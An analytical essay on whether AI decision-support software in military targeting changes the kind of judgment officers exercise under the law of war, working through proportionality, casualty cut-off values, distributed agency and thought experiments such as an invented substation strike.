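If an army one day published figures showing that its reviewers spend an hour on each target, see evidence from several sources and regularly refuse to approve, that would be good evidence that human approval was effective. But the reviewers might still be judging the software instead of the attack, which is a different job from that of officers who choose targets without software.

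### Four claims about what changes

In June 2026, Human Rights Watch warned that decision support can degrade "the human judgment on which legal compliance depends". A warning like this can mean any of four things.

- Replacement: the machine takes over, and nobody reaches a view on the particular attack.
- Deference: an officer could reach her own view, but she follows the machine more than its accuracy warrants.
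- Reframing: the officer does reach her own view, but the machine has shaped the question she is answering.
- Distribution: the view emerges from many exchanges between people and machines, and no one person holds all of it.

Replacement is easiest to see in an autonomous weapon, although even there somebody judged beforehand which targets it could attack, and where. Experiments on automation bias measure deference. Reframing and distribution are harder to detect because they can occur even when an officer has read the whole file and trusted the software the right amount.

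A tennis line judge's work can change in degree or in kind. With stronger glasses, she does the same job better. If cameras call the lines and she only checks that they are working, she has a different job, however carefully she does it, because she now judges whether the equipment is reliable instead of whether the ball was out.

The same test applies to an officer who has approved a strike on a warehouse. She has judged the attack if she can give reasons for it, such as that lorries delivered long crates on three nights and that nobody lives within 200 metres. If she can say only that the program is right 95% of the time, her judgment was about the program. Deference alone is a change in degree, since it would disappear if she trusted the program exactly as much as its record justified. Her judgment has changed in kind if, even then, she would still be judging the program instead of the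 attack.

### The argument for a change in kind

The argument has three premises:

1. Lawful targeting needs a person to weigh the facts of an attack and the alternatives to it.
2. In a human-machine team, the machine selects those facts and alternatives.
3. The person is then left to judge whether to trust an output, and no longer whether to attack.

It follows that the judgment people exercise in such a team is not the kind the law requires, even if they exercise it well.

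The first premise has good support. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that codifies many of the rules on attacks, places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the Geneva researcher Anna Greipl notes that the law of war rarely specifies that these must be human beings, but that experts widely assume it. The duty of precautions also requires attackers who could gain a similar advantage from several targets to choose the one that endangers civilians least. However, "those who" is plural, and the treaty doesn't require one person to weigh everything or to do it all at the last moment.

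The second premise is partly true. Dorsey and Bo warn that targeting software could constrain or even exclude human involvement in decisions that matter legally. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE gives a more reassuring account of Israeli procedures. It says they confine AI to the early, intelligence-gathering phase, and that people later corroborate the intelligence and review the attack's legality. These later checks are a real safeguard if the reviewers bring facts of their own. But people or software choose what goes in the file during the early phase, so confining AI to that phase doesn't by itself refute the premise.

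People overlook alternatives more easily than facts. A commander who wants to stop rocket attacks could bomb the warehouse, cut the road to it, or wait for the lorries to leave town. If her program only ranks the munitions that could destroy the warehouse, she can choose carefully among six bombs without considering the road. She could still think of cutting the road herself, and in a good team she would ask the program about it.

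The third premise is the weakest. An officer who approves an AI-generated target can still check the footage for crates. If she takes the label on trust instead, she has settled only what the building is, and she still has to decide whether destroying it justifies the likely harm to the family next door. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft states the premise in its most extreme form, and is too sweeping when it says that such an officer "is not verifying anything" and only ratifies a recommendation.

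How much is left for her to judge depends on what the program tells her:

| What the program shows | What the officer still has to judge |
|---|---|
| Footage of long crates arriving on three nights | What the building is, and whether to attack it |
| "Rocket store, 0.87" | Whether to believe the label, and whether to attack |
| "Rocket store: strike at 02:00 with the smaller warhead" | Whether to believe the label, whether a better plan exists, and whether to attack at all |
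| "Proportionate strike" | Whether to trust the program, unless she redoes the weighing herself |

The third premise is fully true only in the last row. In that row, the program's output combines a prediction of what will happen with a verdict on whether it is acceptable, so an officer who accepts the output accepts both. Whether teaming changes the nature of human judgment therefore depends more on what the program's output includes than on whether the army calls the arrangement a team or whether that team is a centaur or a minotaur.

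### Proportionality and the reasonable commander

Proportionality is the hardest case because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Lawyers assess the result by asking what a reasonable military commander would have done. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, explains that this means a trained and competent commander in similar conditions, judging in good faith on the information available at the time. Two reasonable commanders can therefore disagree about the same strike.

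Dorsey, a lawyer at Utrecht University, fears that numbers are displacing this judgment. Her main example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which the United States and some of its allies have used in their targeting rules. If expected civilian deaths are below the cut-off, an officer may be able to authorise the strike without asking anyone more senior. Dorsey also cites an Israeli officer's anonymous claim that his army allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for each man who had worn a Hamas uniform.

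Suppose the cut-off is five civilian deaths. A junior officer can then decide on a strike that would kill four children to destroy one parked lorry, while a strike that would kill six civilians to stop a rocket attack on a town has to go to a general. This is defensible as a rule about who decides, because the junior officer still has a duty to refuse the first strike. The danger is that she starts to treat the cut-off as the legal test, and asks whether the deaths would be under five instead of whether they would be excessive. That would change the nature of her judgment, because she could answer the first question correctly without considering what the strike was for.

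Armies used cut-off values well before the current software, so this change doesn't depend on AI. Dorsey presents AI as the next step in a longer trend towards quantification. Software adds speed and scale. An estimate that once took an analyst an hour can appear beside every target on the list, and an officer who sees 300 of them in a week may come to mistake the estimate for the assessment.

Dorsey describes two ways teaming could change human judgment. One is anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first number they see. The staff produce a casualty estimate while choosing weapons, and the commander adjusts her view around it, even if later information should make her start again. The other is deskilling, in which commanders who keep following recommendations lose the ability to assess proportionality themselves. The evidence for deskilling is much weaker, because Dorsey cites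 no measurements of commanders' skill at proportionality before and after they began using software. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) adds that over-reliance on computer models could make civilian harm seem normal.

Dorsey overstates part of her case against the machines. She writes that deterministic data processing rules out any kind of uncertainty, but many models produce probabilities, and a well-designed one can show a range of outcomes. An army can change whether the display shows the commander that range or a single number.

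### One strike and a machine's estimate of the harm

The independent legal researcher Yéelen Marie Geairon uses the example of an electrical substation that serves both an army and a city. All the numbers in the version below are invented.

A substation powers a town, its hospital, and an enemy radar that has no generator. Destroying the substation would disable the radar for a night, allowing helicopters to rescue thirty surrounded soldiers. Three technicians work at the substation at night, and the program estimates that each has a 20% chance of dying in the blast. The commander's screen therefore shows 0.6 expected civilian deaths and a most likely power cut of two days. The hospital has enough generator fuel for three days.

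So far the strike looks easy to justify. But the program also calculated a 20% chance that repairs would take twenty days, because the transformer might be beyond repair. In that case the hospital would have no power for seventeen days, and doctors would expect about ten patients to die. Adding those deaths gives:

0.6 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.6 expected deaths

That is more than four times the figure on the screen. If the cut-off were one death, a junior officer could approve the strike at the lower figure, but a more senior officer would have to decide at the higher one. The two figures differ only in which deaths the program counted.

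A better display would fix that omission, but other harms would still be missing. *Deciding under algorithms* (Geairon) lists improvised repairs and people's use of alternative networks among the things that data sets often miss. Some missing facts would lower the estimate, if local electricians could reconnect the hospital in a day, while others would raise it, if there were an unregistered clinic in a school basement. If this is the third substation the force has hit this month, the town may have run out of spare transformers, and a program that assesses each strike separately won't show that.

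The estimate of 2.6 expected deaths also isn't enough to determine how much the rescue matters, whether that many deaths would be excessive by comparison, or whether there is another way to cut power to the radar. Pilots might cut the single line from the substation to the radar, which would take two more sorties but leave the town's lights on. The program would not have shown this option if someone had asked it only how to destroy the substation.

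The commander should still take the program into account. Geairon points out that an officer without such a tool would know in general that a blackout could harm patients, but would know little about how long it would last or whom it would affect. This commander learned from the program that the hospital had three days of fuel. She can now consider whether to wait for the next fuel delivery or cut the line instead, so she has more to weigh than before.

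That also affects what others can expect of her. The legal test is what harm she could foresee, and Geairon argues that AI raises the level of care expected in applying the existing rules. A commander whose program has shown a 20% chance of a long blackout can't later claim that the blackout was unforeseeable.

The standard for judging commanders could instead shift toward deference to software. Greipl suggests that reliance on software may quietly change how people understand the law. If nearly every commander used the same program, a "reasonable commander" might come to mean one who followed it, and an officer who refused a strike that the program rated as acceptable would have to explain why. Greipl gives no example of this happening. It would be a more fundamental change than one officer's mistake, because the standard for judging commanders would then depend on the software they were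 supposed to judge.

### When judgment is spread across people and machines

Bode (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that it is a mistake to picture people at the top giving orders to machines below. Bode finds this picture in American and British military thinking. For example, a British concept note from 2018 proposes dividing tasks according to what humans and machines each do best. Critics of this approach say that handing a task to a machine changes the work left for humans and creates new weaknesses, such as the vigilance problem Bainbridge described.

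Her alternative is distributed agency. She defines agency as the capacity to make choices and act, and argues that in a human-machine team it arises from the interaction between human and machine. Citing earlier work with Anna Nadibaidze, she says that people who use AI in their decisions share some of their thinking with it, rather than only delegating physical tasks. She concludes that this changes both the character and the outcomes of military decisions.

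In the substation case, the program calculated the length of the blackout, an engineer chose which deaths the screen would show, an analyst asked how to destroy the substation, and the commander compared the result with the lives of thirty soldiers. Describing the decision as hers alone and the rest as equipment would be misleading. If she approved a bad strike, the engineer's choice might explain more of the mistake than her own.

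This describes well how such decisions come about, but it doesn't establish a change in kind. Bode borrows from a theory that counts "whoever or whatever takes part in the process" as a possible actor. By that standard, a paper map with a missing village was already an actor in 1916. She also places forms of distributed agency along a spectrum, from those that leave more room for human choices to those that leave more for the machine's, but these are differences in degree. A large enough difference in degree may amount to a difference in kind, as in the last row of the table above, but anyone who claims this has to say where it happens and why.

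The spectrum is more useful for planning. Bode wants armed forces to map where each use of AI falls on it, and suggests that leaving a lot to the machine may matter less when it processes data than when it nominates targets. An army could map the substation strike this way and discover that an engineer's choice about the display had decided something everyone thought the commander was deciding.

Any account that places agency in the relations between people and machines makes it harder to say whom a court should punish. Bode recognises this problem. She says the law is built around human responsibility and warns that the person in the loop may take the blame for decisions they had little influence over.

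The political theorist Elke Schwarz makes a stronger claim in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*. She argues that the available weapons influence which actions people consider and how they justify them, so technology is not a neutral tool that people simply decide how to use. A system that predicts threats and recommends responses pushes its users towards acting quickly, since each recommendation seems to need an immediate answer. It also represents the world through data, which can capture the transformer's repair time more easily than the fear in a town without power.

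Schwarz starts from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which also underlies the tracking and tracing conditions, but she is much less hopeful than the Delft philosophers. They ask whether the whole system, including its designers and procedures, responds to moral reasons, while Schwarz asks whether the operator can respond to them given the information and the little time available. Both questions are fair, and they can have different answers for the same system. For example, a weapon that reliably spared ambulances would protect their passengers even if its operator had stopped thinking about them.

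She also fears that people who keep choosing among a machine's recommendations will lose the habit of thinking morally, so that killing becomes an easy technical choice. Her evidence for this last claim is thin, because the studies she cites mostly concern automation bias and people's tendency to attribute authority to computers, and don't show that an officer's conscience weakens over the years. An army could test for this by having officers judge difficult cases without software before they join a targeting cell, then judge the same cases again two years later. She accepts that training and experience might help but, like Wood and Rebera, worries that frequent software updates could undo what operators have learned.

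### The case that nothing fundamental has changed

Commanders have depended on staffs for centuries. A staff decides which reports reach the general, draws the map and drafts the courses of action, often making clear which one it prefers. Generals have rarely checked the underlying information firsthand. If receiving selected facts and options changes the nature of judgment, that change came long before computers, and the law of war has allowed for it since.

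The defence of human judgment may also rest on an imaginary human. The international lawyer Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and keeps fear and anger out of it. He describes a great deal of research on how real people in uniform decide:

- In experiments with Patriot operators, the same facts about an aircraft led to different decisions depending on their order. The earlier a misleading clue appeared, the more likely operators were to rely on it.
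- In a simulation of shipboard air defence, experienced tactical officers showed the same biases as trainees.
- After an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, seven of them children, the general who investigated cited confirmation bias. The military expected an attack from a car of that make and model, and the drone's operators discounted signs that this was a different one.

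Heller sees no reason to think that people are better than machines at proportionality. He accepts that machines will struggle to assess military advantage, and that advantage and harm can't always be quantified and compared. But soldiers have the same problem, and he cites scholars who report that many military lawyers doubt whether soldiers can truly apply the test. He also argues that an autonomous weapon only carries out rules that people wrote in advance, when they had time to think, and doesn't decide anything itself. On his account, human judgment moves to an earlier stage and probably improves.

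Some of the experimental evidence supports this side too. West Point cadets responded to advice from a human and from an AI at similar rates, which suggests that officers may treat a program much as they treat any other adviser. Supporters of these systems also expect them to reduce human error and civilian harm, although Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* says such claims fit poorly with reports from recent wars.

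The comparison with staffs is the hardest of these points to answer. Human staffs also select facts and alternatives, so the second premise does not show that AI has changed anything in kind. But a staff officer has legal duties of her own, can voice unease about a target without being asked, and may refuse to sign the file. A hundred analysts are also less likely to share a flaw than a hundred copies of one program. These differences are smaller in a staff where nobody dares to contradict the general, and Heller rightly points out that soldiers are prone to groupthink.

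Heller's evidence that people judge proportionality badly doesn't show whether a person who approves a machine's verdict is still judging proportionality. It does count against opposing software on the grounds that human judgment works so well, since an army might save lives by using software even if the software changes what the person does.

Much of his evidence also concerns frightened or exhausted people with seconds to act. He acknowledges that slow, deliberate thinking is less prone to bias, and staff at a headquarters may have hours to plan a strike on a substation. But the Kabul strike shows that preconceptions can persist even when no enemy is shooting at the people who hold them. The Patriot experiments actually help Dorsey's argument. If operators rely too much on the first clue they get, a program that always provides that clue has unusual influence over the result.

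The cadet experiment also can't show how cadets would respond to advice that three deaths were acceptable, because identifying an aircraft has a right answer and cadets who followed advice were correcting a factual belief. People may also follow a machine when they would not follow a person, as they did in Klingbeil's experiment on cooperating with strangers.

### Three thought experiments

#### The same advice from an analyst and a machine

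Suppose a commander receives the message "Rocket store, three civilian deaths expected, strike at two" from an analyst on Monday, and the same message on Tuesday from a program with the same record of accuracy. If she approves both strikes without asking anything, she has simply trusted a source both times, and those who see no fundamental change in human judgment are right about her case.

If she asks why the figure is three, the analyst might say that he left out the basement because he assumed nobody slept there, and she can send someone to check. Schwarz similarly writes that an operator who receives a kill order from a commander usually knows something about the commander's training and prejudices, and so may know when to challenge him, but has no such knowledge of an opaque system. A program that could answer questions honestly would remove much of this difference.

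One difference would remain, because the analyst also had to decide whether to send the sentence. He could have objected or refused if he had thought the strike was wrong, so his advice comes with a second person's judgment of the attack. The program's advice doesn't, however accurate it is. That leaves only the commander to weigh the strike on Tuesday, and if she merely trusts her source on both days, nobody weighs it on Tuesday. Replacing the analyst can therefore change the nature of the team's judgment even if the commander's part stays the same.

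This depends on the analyst using his freedom. If he only reads out a number from his own screen and would be punished for objecting, the Monday case is no better than the Tuesday case.

#### A machine that is never wrong

If a program always correctly identified what a building contained and predicted exactly how many people a strike would kill, an officer would have no reason to double-check it, and following it could never count as automation bias. But she would still have to decide whether destroying one lorry was worth three lives. She might face that question more directly than any commander before her, because she couldn't hope that the estimate was too high.

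This suggests that a person who relies on a machine for facts, even completely, still makes the central part of the judgment. The argument that teaming changes the nature of human judgment is wrong if it treats all trust in machine outputs alike.

If the program is also never wrong about whether harm is excessive, the officer can add nothing to its accuracy. She only has to judge whether this really is the infallible program. This changes the kind of judgment she makes, even without any error or bias. Heller would presumably welcome such a machine, but Schwarz would not, because she thinks killing should always trouble the person who does it.

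The example also shows why no army could know that it had such a program. Reasonable commanders disagree about what is excessive, so testers could only compare the program's judgments with those of people they had chosen, and a perfect record would only mean that the program agreed with those people.

#### A machine that gives only reasons against attacking

In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) writes that the outcome might have been different if AI had combined the sensor data and pointed out contradictions, but he would still not let a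 machine make the decision.

Suppose a program only listed reasons to hold fire, such as that the position doesn't match the enemy's last known location or that a friendly patrol is overdue, and never proposed a target or called a strike acceptable. It would still select facts and frame the decision as much as any targeting program does. But Ramos couldn't have approved the attack by agreeing with the program, because it would not have recommended one. He would have had to find his own reasons for firing and decide whether they outweighed the reasons against.

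Framing alone is not enough to change the nature of judgment, or this machine would change it too. It seems to matter more whether a person can decide to attack simply by accepting an output. An army could apply this to the substation program by having it show the twenty-day blackout, the hospital's fuel and the alternative of cutting the line, without a verdict or a green light. The commander would then have to write down why the rescue justified the risk.

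Such a program isn't neutral, because it would sometimes delay a lawful strike on a launcher about to fire on a town, and its warnings would not have included the people the launcher killed. Commanders might also start to treat an empty list of warnings as permission to attack, and could then once again approve an attack by accepting what was on the screen.
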